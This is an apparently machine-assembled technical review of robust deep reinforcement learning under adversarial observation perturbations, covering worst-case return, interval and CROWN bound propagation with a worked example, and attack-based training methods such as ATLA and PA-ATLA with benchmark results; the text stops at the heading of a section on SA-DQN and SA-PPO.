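# Training reinforcement learning agents on a lower bound of their return under adversarial perturbations

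## Perturbed observations, worst-case return and bounds on a network's output

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns each observation into an action. Such agents play many video games better than people, and developers have applied them to control problems such as autonomous driving, where a wrong action can do serious harm.

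Small changes to the input can make such a network fail. Huang and colleagues showed this on Atari games in 2017 by altering the pixels the agent received. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a standard agent won Pong 21 to 0 but lost 21 to 0 when an attacker could shift each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

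One defence is adversarial training, which runs an attack while the agent learns and trains the agent on the altered observations that the attack finds. Relaxation-based training instead computes limits that the network's output cannot exceed under any allowed change to the observation, and trains the agent against the worst case within those limits. The limits hold even for changes that no attack has found, but they are usually wider than the range of outputs that the allowed changes can produce, so the agent trains partly against outputs that cannot occur. The main methods that use such limits are SA-DQN, SA-PPO, RADIAL, WocaR-RL and CAROL, which differ chiefly in the quantity they bound.

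### Reinforcement learning in brief

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

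An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The return is the total reward the agent accumulates over the episode, either as a plain sum or as a discounted sum, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which later rewards count for less. Training usually aims to maximize the discounted return, while game scores and benchmark results are mostly undiscounted. "Nominal" describes a quantity in the absence of an attack, as in nominal return.

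Most algorithms also estimate how good a situation is. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than what the policy would do on average. A network that estimates such quantities is called a critic.

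Two algorithms recur throughout the literature on robust agents. The deep Q-network (DQN) learns Q-values for a small set of actions and always takes the action with the highest one. In a form that Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use, its loss is

$$L_{\text{DQN}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

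The first two terms are the reward just received and the discounted Q-value of the best next action, according to a second copy of the network. Their sum is the regression target, and training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy directly, and also works when actions are continuous, such as the torques in a robot's joints. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\eta,\,1+\eta)\,A\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(a\mid s;\theta)}{\pi(a\mid s;\theta_{\text{old}})}.$$

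Here $\rho$ is the new policy's probability of an action that the old policy took, divided by the old policy's probability of that action. If the action had a positive advantage, the loss falls as $\rho$ rises, but only until $\rho$ reaches $1+\eta$. This clipping keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data.

### An adversary between the environment and the agent

Zhang and colleagues introduced the usual formalization of perturbed observations, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, an adversary reports a state $\nu(s)$ chosen from a set $B(s)$ of permitted observations. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$, but the environment still transitions from the true state $s$, by the same rule as before. The adversary can therefore do harm only by making the agent choose bad actions. For example, a small error in a car's GPS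 reading doesn't move the car, but a steering command suited to the reported position may drive it into a wall.

In most experiments $B(s)$ is a box around the true state, $B(s)=\{\hat s: |\hat s_i-s_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the adversary may make to any single pixel or sensor reading. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1/255 for Atari games and, in their PPO tests, to between 0.05 and 0.075 for the normalised sensor readings of simulated walking robots.

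The adversary is deliberately strong. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, assumes an attacker with access to the policy, every defence in place and the true state at each step. Few real attackers know that much, but a guarantee against one who does also covers sensor noise and calibration errors of the same size.

Older models of uncertainty do not fit this case. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, but the transition rule may be worse than expected, as when a robot's leg is heavier than the designer assumed. In a partially observable process, the agent sees only imperfect observations, but these follow fixed probabilities. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) points out that under attack, the distribution of observations depends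 on the adversary's choices, which fixed probabilities cannot express.

### The worst-case return

The aim of robust training is a policy that does well against the most damaging adversary within the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu(s)\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

For a fixed policy, the inner minimum is its worst-case return.

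The outer maximum already differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but this can fail when an adversary perturbs the observations. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can misreport every state so that every action is wrong. A policy that ignores its observations and picks actions at random still earns something, because the adversary cannot influence its actions. Zhang and colleagues also prove that there may be no policy that is best from every state at once, since protection in one state can reduce return in another.

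They considered only agents that act on the current observation. Kaplowitz and colleagues show that in the same three-state example, no policy is best from every starting state even for an agent with full memory, which can notice suspicious patterns in what it sees. A best policy does exist once the distribution of starting states is fixed, and they give an algorithm that approximates it. Their tests go up to the Atari game Freeway with a planning horizon of 12 steps, which is far shorter than a whole game.

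The inner minimum is the obstacle for every method that trains a large network. On paper it looks manageable. For a fixed policy, the value $\underline V(s)$ under the strongest adversary satisfies a recursive equation, which Zhang and colleagues derive:

$$\underline V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\underline V(s')\big].$$

In state $s$ the adversary picks the report $\hat s$ that leads to the lowest combined immediate reward and future value. If the states fit in a table, repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $\underline V$ converges to the solution.

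Two things prevent this for a deep network. The first is the difficulty of computing the minimum over $\hat s$. A typical network consists of linear layers with the function $\operatorname{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ between them. If a hidden unit's input $z$ can be either negative or positive within the box $B(s)$, the unit is unstable, meaning it may be off for some observations and on for others. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) describes the standard exact formulation, in which each unstable unit needs its own binary variable, so 100 of them leave up to $2^{100}$ combinations to search. Good solvers skip most of these, but the problem remains NP-hard, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that many instances are still infeasible within a reasonable computing budget. Training would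 require solving such an instance at every state of every batch.

The second difficulty is that an action the adversary provokes now changes which states the agent meets later, so the most damaging plan may do slightly less harm at first in order to steer the agent into a fatal state. When the states do not fit in a table, the possible trajectories have to be followed individually, and Oikarinen and colleagues observe that their number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If the adversary can force either of two actions at each of 80 steps, there are $2^{80}$ sequences, about $10^{24}$.

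Practical methods therefore replace the minimum with an estimate they can compute. An attack's estimate is too optimistic whenever a worse perturbation exists than the one it found. A relaxation errs on the pessimistic side, because it replaces the exact set of outputs the network can produce under perturbation with a larger set that is easier to compute, and takes the worst member.

### Interval bound propagation

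The cheapest relaxation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network. The procedure starts from the box of permitted observations, in which coordinate $i$ lies between $x_i-\varepsilon$ and $x_i+\varepsilon$. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the step through a linear layer $z=Wx+b$ in terms of the box's centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$:

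$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,\qquad \underline z=\mu'-r',\qquad \overline z=\mu'+r'.$$

The layer transforms the centre like an ordinary input. It multiplies the radius by the absolute values of the weights, because a negative weight reverses the direction of a change in the input but still adds to the spread of the output. Tsay states the same rule using the signs of the weights: the lowest possible $z$ comes from the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to each limit gives the limits of its output. Repeating both steps layer by layer gives limits for the network's outputs.

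These limits are sound, meaning that no observation in the box can push an output beyond them. Computing them takes roughly as much compute as one additional pass through the network. Each limit is calculated from the same weights by the same simple operations, so it is differentiable with respect to the weights. A loss that contains IBP limits can therefore be minimised by gradient descent, like an ordinary loss.

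The weakness is that the procedure treats the units of a layer as if they varied independently. A network small enough to work through by hand shows what this costs. It has one input $x$, two hidden units and two actions:

$$h_1=\operatorname{ReLU}(x),\quad h_2=\operatorname{ReLU}(2x-1),\quad Q(\text{left})=2h_1-h_2,\quad Q(\text{right})=0.5\,h_2.$$

The true observation is $x=1$ and the budget is $\varepsilon=0.2$, so the adversary can report anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The first hidden unit has centre 1 and radius 0.2, so its limits are [0.8, 1.2]. The second has centre 1 and radius 0.4, so its limits are [0.6, 1.4]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. For Q(left), the centre is $2\cdot1-1=1$ and the radius is $2\cdot0.2+0.4=0.8$, which gives [0.2, 1.8]. For Q(right), the centre is 0.5 and the radius is 0.2, which gives [0.3, 0.7].

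The interval for Q(right) is exact, but the one for Q(left) is far too wide. As long as both units are switched on, $Q(\text{left})=2x-(2x-1)=1$, whatever the adversary reports. The lower limit of 0.2 would require both $h_1=0.8$ and $h_2=1.4$, so the observation would have to equal 0.8 and 1.2 at the same time.

The agent goes left under every permitted perturbation, because going left has a value of 1 and the alternative has a value of at most 0.7. IBP cannot prove this, because its lower bound on the value of going left is 0.2, which is below 0.7. In this network, the preferred action is safe for every budget below 0.5, but the IBP bounds prove this only for budgets below 0.1. In a deeper network, the excess width of the bounds at one layer carries into the next and grows there.

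### CROWN

CROWN, a tighter relaxation that takes more computation, avoids part of this loss by tracking how each unit depends on the input. For every unit, it keeps one linear function of the input that stays below the unit's value and one that stays above. *TorchLean* (2026) states that the result is tighter than IBP whenever correlations between coordinates matter. To bound an output, CROWN works backwards from the last layer, replacing each hidden unit with its linear limits and simplifying, so that contributions which cancel in the network also cancel in the bound. It inserts the range of the input only at the end.

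A ReLU that is always on or always off within the box is linear there, so the substitution loses no precision, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Both hidden units in the example are always on, so CROWN computes the exact value, $2x-(2x-1)=1$, and would certify the action.

CROWN has to approximate unstable units. If the budget in the example rises to 0.6, the observation ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and the input to the second unit from −0.2 to 2.2. Over that range CROWN encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the graph's two end points, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With slope 1 the limits for Q(left) are [0.8, 1], which is again the true range, whereas IBP gives [−1.4, 3.2]. With slope 0 the upper limit would be 3.2, the same as IBP's. An optimised version,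 α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes, but its limits are still somewhat loose because it starts from a separate interval for each hidden unit. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) finds that this looseness can be large when the budget limits the overall (Euclidean) size of a change instead of the change per coordinate. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear limits only for the final outputs.

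Melis and colleagues report that image classifiers trained with tighter relaxations consistently do worse than those trained with IBP, although one would expect the reverse. They cite Jovanović and colleagues (2022), who attribute this to the tighter bounds changing abruptly as the weights change, which makes them harder to minimise. Whether the same holds in reinforcement learning has to be tested separately. Oikarinen and colleagues chose IBP for RADIAL because of its speed.

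### Attack, truth and bound

The difference between the two kinds of training comes down to one inequality. For a given state $s$ and a loss $L$,

$$L(\hat s_{\text{attack}})\ \le\ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}L(\hat s)\ \le\ \overline L(s,\varepsilon).$$

The left term is the loss at an observation found by an attack. The middle term is the true maximum, which takes too much computation to find. The right term is the largest loss compatible with the limits from a relaxation. The first inequality holds because the attacked observation is one of the permitted observations, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over them. The second holds because the relaxation includes every output that the network can produce.

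The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the true observation, finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step that way, and moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. Then it repeats. Zhang and colleagues used 10 such steps in their Atari tests, and 50 against their most robust agents. An agent can be trained against PGD or against a learned attacker, a second agent that is rewarded when the first one fails. In both cases, a weaker search gives a lower value for the left-hand quantity.

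In the example, suppose the regression target for Q(left) is 1, so the loss is $(Q(\text{left})-1)^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ every permitted observation gives Q(left) = 1, so the attack finds the true maximum loss, which is 0. IBP only bounds Q(left) between 0.2 and 1.8, and the largest loss in that interval is $0.8^2=0.64$. Training on the IBP bound would therefore change this network even though its worst-case loss is already 0, whereas adversarial training would leave it as it is.

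At $\varepsilon=0.6$ the box extends below $x=0.5$, where the second hidden unit switches off and Q(left) falls to $2x$. Q(left) is 0.8 at the edge of the box, so the true maximum loss is 0.04. PGD that starts from $x=1$ reports 0 because the loss is flat there and gives it no direction in which to move. A start at a random point in the box would succeed only about one time in twelve.

| Loss on Q(left), target 1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.6 |
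|---|---|---|
| Found by PGD from x = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True maximum | 0 | 0.04 |
| CROWN bound (slope 1) | 0 | 0.04 |
| IBP bound | 0.64 | 5.76 |

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side of the inequality, but this doesn't bound the true maximum, which may occur at a point the attack doesn't find. Relaxation-based training lowers the right-hand side, which the true maximum can never exceed. A low bound is a certificate, or proof, that the stated limit holds for every perturbation within the budget.

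The excess in the 0.64 comes from the radius $2\cdot0.2+1\cdot0.4$, which uses the absolute values of the two output weights. Gradient descent can reduce it only by shrinking those weights (or the ones before them) and letting a constant term supply the value 1. IBP is accurate on the resulting network. Such a crude relaxation is usable because it is much less loose on a network trained against it than on an ordinary one. But this training also favours small weights and outputs that hardly react to the input, even where a reaction would be useful. An agent that barely responds to what it sees would be hard to mislead but would play badly. Kaulen and colleagues note that classifiers trained on such bounds generally do far worse on unperturbed data than conventional ones.

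### Four quantities that a method may bound

In image classification, the inequality provides most of what is needed to show robustness, because the failure is a wrong label. A reinforcement learning agent fails when its return is low, and several steps separate its network's output from the return of an episode. Methods differ in where they place their bound between the two.

IBP and CROWN compute bounds on the network's output, meaning the Q-values or action probabilities at one state. If the lower bound of the preferred action lies above the upper bounds of all others, no permitted perturbation can change the action there. Training can aim to make this true in as many states as possible or, more generally, to keep the outputs from changing, as SA-DQN and SA-PPO do. Bounds on the output do not measure how much return the agent would lose if its action changed. Oikarinen and colleagues trained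 a Pong agent for which they could certify only 89.4 per cent of actions as unchangeable at a budget of 1/255, and it still won every point under a PGD attack of that size. Some of the remaining actions may have been unchangeable even though this could not be certified, and changing others may not have affected the score. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss of value under the strongest adversary is at most a constant times the largest change in the action probabilities. That constant contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 9,900 for $\gamma=0.99$.

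RADIAL's PPO version bounds the training loss. This bound reflects the consequences of an action, because the PPO loss weights each action by its advantage. However, the advantages are estimated from unperturbed play, which may contain few of the states into which an adversary would lead the agent. The meaning of a low loss also depends on which loss is used. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.6$, the loss on Q(left) is exactly 0 at $x=1.6$, but Q(right) is 1.1 there and the agent turns the wrong way. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defence" for this kind of training because it cannot provide certificates for data that the network has not seen.

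Value is the first of the four quantities to account for what happens after the current step. The recursion for $\underline V$ includes the later effects of each perturbation, so a policy trained to raise $\underline V$ would learn to protect the decisions that matter and ignore the rest. WocaR-RL takes this approach by training a second critic to estimate the value under the worst actions that an adversary could provoke. Since that critic is a neural network fitted to data, its output is an estimate of a bound, and the proof holds only to the extent that the fit is accurate.

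The last quantity is the return of a whole episode, which CAROL sets out to bound. For a return the inequality runs the other way round, because the adversary wants it low:

$$\text{certified lower bound}\ \le\ \text{worst-case return}\ \le\ \text{return under any attack found}.$$

Oikarinen and colleagues describe the most direct way to obtain the left-hand side. At each state, a relaxation yields a superset of the actions that an adversary could make the policy choose. The method then follows all of these actions and keeps the lowest total reward. If the policy and environment are both deterministic, the result is a true lower bound, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead uses policies that act on observations with random noise added, and its optimisation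 problem is again non-convex. To train on a certified return, a method has to follow the perturbed actions through the environment, which requires a model of how the environment responds. Slack in the bound at one step also widens the set of states from which the next step begins.

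## Training on attacked observations: gradient attacks and learned attackers

Adversarial training is the baseline for every relaxation-based method. It trains the network with an ordinary algorithm such as DQN or PPO, but on observations that an attack has altered. Versions differ mainly in how the attack generates its perturbations. Early versions followed a gradient at each step separately, while later ones train a second network to minimize the agent's return over the whole episode.

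### Gradient attacks

Most of the early work used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is PGD cut down to a single large step:

$$\hat s=s+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big).$$

The attack shifts every coordinate of the observation by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss $J$. One step takes little enough computation to run at every frame of a game. The choice of $J$ determines what counts as harm.

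Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, trained a Pong agent with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate from several games running in parallel. Their attack raised the loss $-\log\pi(a^*\mid s)$, which makes the agent's currently preferred action $a^*$ less likely. Once the agent played well, they kept training it with a perturbation on every frame, then froze the network and attacked it again. The retrained agent withstood FGSM, even at budgets well above the one used in retraining. Retraining on random noise also helped the agent resist attacks.

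Kos and Song also perturbed one frame by varying amounts, along the attack's direction and a random direction, and mapped which action the agent chose. The map consisted of many small regions, and after retraining it looked, if anything, more fragmented. This is only one frame, but it suggests that the agent had learned to resist FGSM without learning to act consistently on similar images. They warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still succeed.

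Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, varied how often they attacked the agent. They trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until the scores had nearly levelled off, then applied FGSM to each frame with probability $p$ and a budget of 0.004, about 1/255. At $p=0.2$ and $p=0.4$, the scores fell, reached a low point and recovered. At $p=0.8$ and $p=1$, they did not recover within the experiment. According to Behzadan and Munir, the likely explanation is that DQN learns from random samples of stored experience, so the store must first contain enough perturbed frames. The agents that recovered played almost as well as before when there was no attack, and better than an ordinary agent when FGSM altered every frame.

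Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) proposed a different loss in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, because they objected that making the best action less likely need not make the worst one more likely. Their attack lowers $-\log\pi(a_w\mid s)$, where $a_w$ is the action with the lowest Q-value. It tries several step lengths along the gradient and keeps the observation for which the agent's chosen action has the lowest Q-value. They retrained agents on two small control problems and two simulated robots, and these agents then coped better with changes in physical parameters such as the mass of a cart or the length of a pole. They did not test the retrained agents on attacked observations, so the experiment does not establish the agents' worst-case return. When other researchers later ran that test, the method did worse than ordinary PPO on two of four robots.

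### Why a one-step loss can miss the worst case

All these attacks choose each perturbation for its effect on the current action. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) group the attacks by objective: making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely, minimising the Q-value of the chosen action, or changing the action probabilities as much as possible. For each objective, they construct a small environment in which an attack can achieve that objective perfectly without minimising the return.

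A simplified version of their examples has two decisions. At a junction, the agent can take a side road worth 5 or continue to a bridge. On the bridge, the right action earns 10 and the wrong one earns 0. The agent normally continues and collects 10. Suppose the adversary can change the agent's action in both places. Under all four objectives, an adversary at the junction would choose the side road, because it is the worse action and differs from the agent's choice, and the return would be 5. An adversary that leaves the junction alone and changes the action on the bridge reduces the return to 0.

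The error lies in the Q-value. An attack that minimises it solves

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi$ assumes that nobody interferes after the current step. The recursion for $\underline V$, the value under the strongest adversary, has the same form, but it values the next state by $\underline V(s')$, which includes all later attacks. At the junction, $Q^\pi$ puts the bridge at 10, although the bridge is worth 0 to an agent under attack. Training on the weaker attack also teaches the agent little about the bridge, because the agent never gets there as long as the attack at the junction succeeds.

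The timing of an attack also matters in practice, and a loss that treats every frame alike doesn't account for it. Kos and Song tested two attacks that each perturbed about 120 frames per game of Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame did little damage, but perturbing only the frames where the agent's value estimate was high was very effective.

### The strongest attacker as a decision process

An attacker that plans ahead has to solve a reinforcement learning problem of its own. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turn this fact into a training method. If the agent's policy is fixed, the agent is, from the attacker's side, just another part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state $s$, and its "action" is the report $\hat s$ that it passes to the agent. The next state then follows the rule

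$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Reports outside $B(s)$ carry a penalty so large that the best attacker never uses them.

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so under mild conditions it has a best policy, and that policy is the strongest adversary from every starting state. In the example above, such an attacker would try both plans and learn to wait for the bridge, because waiting reduces the agent's return more. The result holds only if the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation.

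To attack a deep network agent, Zhang and colleagues train a second network with PPO. It receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the procedure clips to the allowed box before the agent sees it. Training the attacker requires running the agent many times, but it doesn't require the agent's gradients or a model of the environment. Because the attacker is an imperfectly trained network, it may miss the worst case, and Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe it.

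The learned attacker was stronger than the five other attacks tested against ordinary PPO agents on four simulated robots. On the four-legged Ant, the agent's return without an attack was 5,687. The best earlier attack reduced it to 268, and the robot hardly moved. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

### Alternating training with learned adversaries

A better attacker makes better training data, but it becomes outdated as soon as the agent changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore train both together, in a method they call alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). After initialising both networks, it repeats two steps:

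1. Hold the attacker fixed and let the agent play on the observations that the attacker alters. Update the agent with PPO to raise its return.
2. Hold the agent fixed and let the attacker alter its observations in a new batch of play. Update the attacker with PPO to lower the agent's return.

In the experiments, the agent and the attacker each get one update per round. Both the agent's policy and its advantage estimates use the altered observations. Training on the true states gave worse results.

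The first step is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent doesn't see the true state. A fixed attacker produces observations with fixed probabilities, so the agent faces a partially observable process, in which the best policy generally needs memory. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the attacker may report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The policy that is best without an attacker repeatedly walks into a trap, even when it is stored exactly in a table rather than approximated by a neural network. An approximate solver for partially observable processes finds a policy with eight internal memory states that almost cancels the attack. Such solvers cannot handle large problems, so for the robots Zhang and colleagues use an LSTM, a network that carries information from one time step to the next.

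The tests covered Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, with budgets of 0.075, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15 respectively. Observations in these environments have between 11 and 111 sensor readings. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. They tested it against six kinds of attack, including 100 to 200 learned attackers with different settings. The table gives the nominal return, followed by the lowest return under any of these attacks.

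| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Gradient attacks, after Pattanaik | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
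| SA-PPO, no memory | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA, LSTM and smoothness penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Agents trained against learned attackers clearly did better than agents trained on gradient attacks on all robots. Memory helped further, but only when the agent also trained against a learned attacker. An LSTM agent trained without an attacker did little better than ordinary PPO under attack, and it did worse on HalfCheetah.

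SA-PPO uses a relaxation to limit how far the agent's action can change. The paper says ATLA without memory beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in its reported results SA-PPO is ahead on all four robots. The LSTM version of ATLA does lead on Hopper and Walker2d, but by margins that are small compared with the spread between episodes.

On Ant, which has by far the most sensor readings, ATLA alone left the agent vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two faults: a policy that makes poor decisions when observations are unreliable, and a network whose output jumps when its input barely changes. They argue that ATLA mainly addresses the first. The method in the last row of the table adds a penalty on changes in the output, similar to SA-PPO's, and gives the highest return under attack on every robot.

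### PA-ATLA: a smaller problem for the attacker

ATLA's attacker has to output a change to every sensor reading. For a game this means a change to every pixel, although the agent may have only a handful of actions. Sun and colleagues divide the work between two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides what the agent should be made to do. An "actor", which involves no learning, then looks for the perturbation that brings this about. If the agent always takes its most probable action, the director names a target action $\hat a$ and the actor solves

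$$\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid\tilde s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\Big].$$

A positive result means that the agent takes the target action. For an agent that samples its actions, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor moves them as far that way as the budget allows. For robots with continuous actions, the actor moves the agent's action as close as possible to the director's target.

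Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, combined with a perfect actor, is a strongest possible adversary. The proof uses the fact that some worst perturbed policy always lies at the outer edge of what the budget permits, so it is enough to search over directions. In the experiments, however, the actor takes a single FGSM step, which may fall short of that edge, so the guarantee may not hold for the attack they ran. The actor also needs the agent's gradients, which are always available when the attack is used to train that agent.

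They call the attack PA-AD. PA-ATLA uses the same alternating training as ATLA but replaces ATLA's attacker with PA-AD. They also used PA-AD to attack the agents previously considered robust. The table gives the lowest return before and after they added PA-AD to the set of attacks.

| Lowest return under attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, earlier attacks | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
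| SA-PPO, with PA-AD | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 |
| Best ATLA version, earlier attacks | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |
| Best ATLA version, with PA-AD | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA, with PA-AD | 1,529 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 |

PA-ATLA's nominal returns of 3,449, 4,178, 6,289 and 5,469 exceed those of the best ATLA version on every robot. It also leads by at least 1,024 points under attack by PA-AD, partly because it trained against that attacker. Against ATLA's own attacker, the ATLA agents do slightly better, by at most 243 points. PA-ATLA therefore seems to depend less on having trained against the attacker it faces.

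### Extra samples and attackers that fail to learn

PPO learns only from data that the current networks produced, so each round of ATLA needs one batch of play for the agent and another for the attacker. On the three smaller robots, Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps and ordinary PPO for 2 million. On Ant, they trained both for 10 million. They found that longer training did not help ordinary PPO under strong attacks, so the extra steps alone do not explain ATLA's robustness. PA-ATLA needs fewer steps. With 5 million on Ant, half the usual number, its agent still earned 2,403 under PA-AD, whereas ATLA's earned −18.

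A more serious problem is that the attacker may not learn to attack. Sun and colleagues trained ATLA's kind of attacker against a DQN agent in Pong for as many steps as PA-AD. The agent scored 20 out of 21 under this attack, compared with −21 under PA-AD at the same tiny budget. On Walker2d, they tried 216 combinations of training settings for ATLA's kind of attacker. Most left the return between 4,000 and 4,500, about the same as without an attack, and only one brought it below 2,000. PA-AD did better, but it brought the return below 2,000 with only about a fifth of its settings.

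An evaluator can train hundreds of attackers and keep the best, but alternating training relies on one. If that attacker is weak, the agent can earn a high return during training without being robust. Zhang and colleagues report that their training converged reliably on all four robots, but a weak attacker would also produce a steady return. Robustness can also decline later in training. The Hopper agent's return under one of the earlier attacks fell from 3,181 after 80 per cent of training to 2,244 at the end.

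The same weakness affects the final measurement, where any error overstates the agent's robustness. The Ant agent that had earned 3,765 against hundreds of attackers lost 94 per cent of that against one stronger attacker. SA-PPO's drop on Ant was even larger. PA-ATLA's figures could be revised down in the same way.

Recent work tries to make attack-based training more efficient and stable. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that the earlier alternating methods need twice the usual number of training steps, and proposes a "virtual" alternation for algorithms that can reuse old experience. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses attack strength. An attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak produces little robustness. The DQN agents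 that never recovered at $p=0.8$ fit the first case.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) returns to gradient attacks, using them to train agents that must find routes without colliding. It computes FGSM or PGD perturbations against a frozen, previously trained network and applies them to only a fraction of each training batch. It also adds SA-PPO's penalty, whose weight is zero early in training and then gradually rises, and keeps the version of the agent that scores best on a separate set of attacked cases. Using a frozen network keeps the attack stable and removes the risk that a learned attacker fails to keep up with the agent. But perturbations designed for the old network may be far from the worst ones for the new agent.

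### What attacks offer that bounds do not

Every perturbation an attack finds is one the adversary could use, so the agent never trains against outputs that no allowed perturbation can cause. This matters most at large budgets, where relaxations become loose. On HalfCheetah and Ant, which had the largest budget, ATLA without memory kept nominal returns of 5,417 and 4,894, while SA-PPO's fell to 3,632 and 4,292. SA-PPO had the higher nominal returns on Hopper and Walker2d, and it kept more of its return under attack in all four environments.

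Attacks also require little of the network's architecture. A learned attacker only requires running the agent. A relaxation needs a rule for bounding each type of layer, and the computation it requires grows quickly for networks with memory. Zhang and colleagues used a short gradient search for the smoothness penalty in their best agents because relaxations of LSTMs took too much computation.

Finally, a learned attacker is trained directly to lower the agent's return, which bounds on the output at a single state do not take into account. It learns by trial and error which states matter, without a model of the environment.

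## Bounding how far the agent's action can change: SA-DQN and SA-PPO

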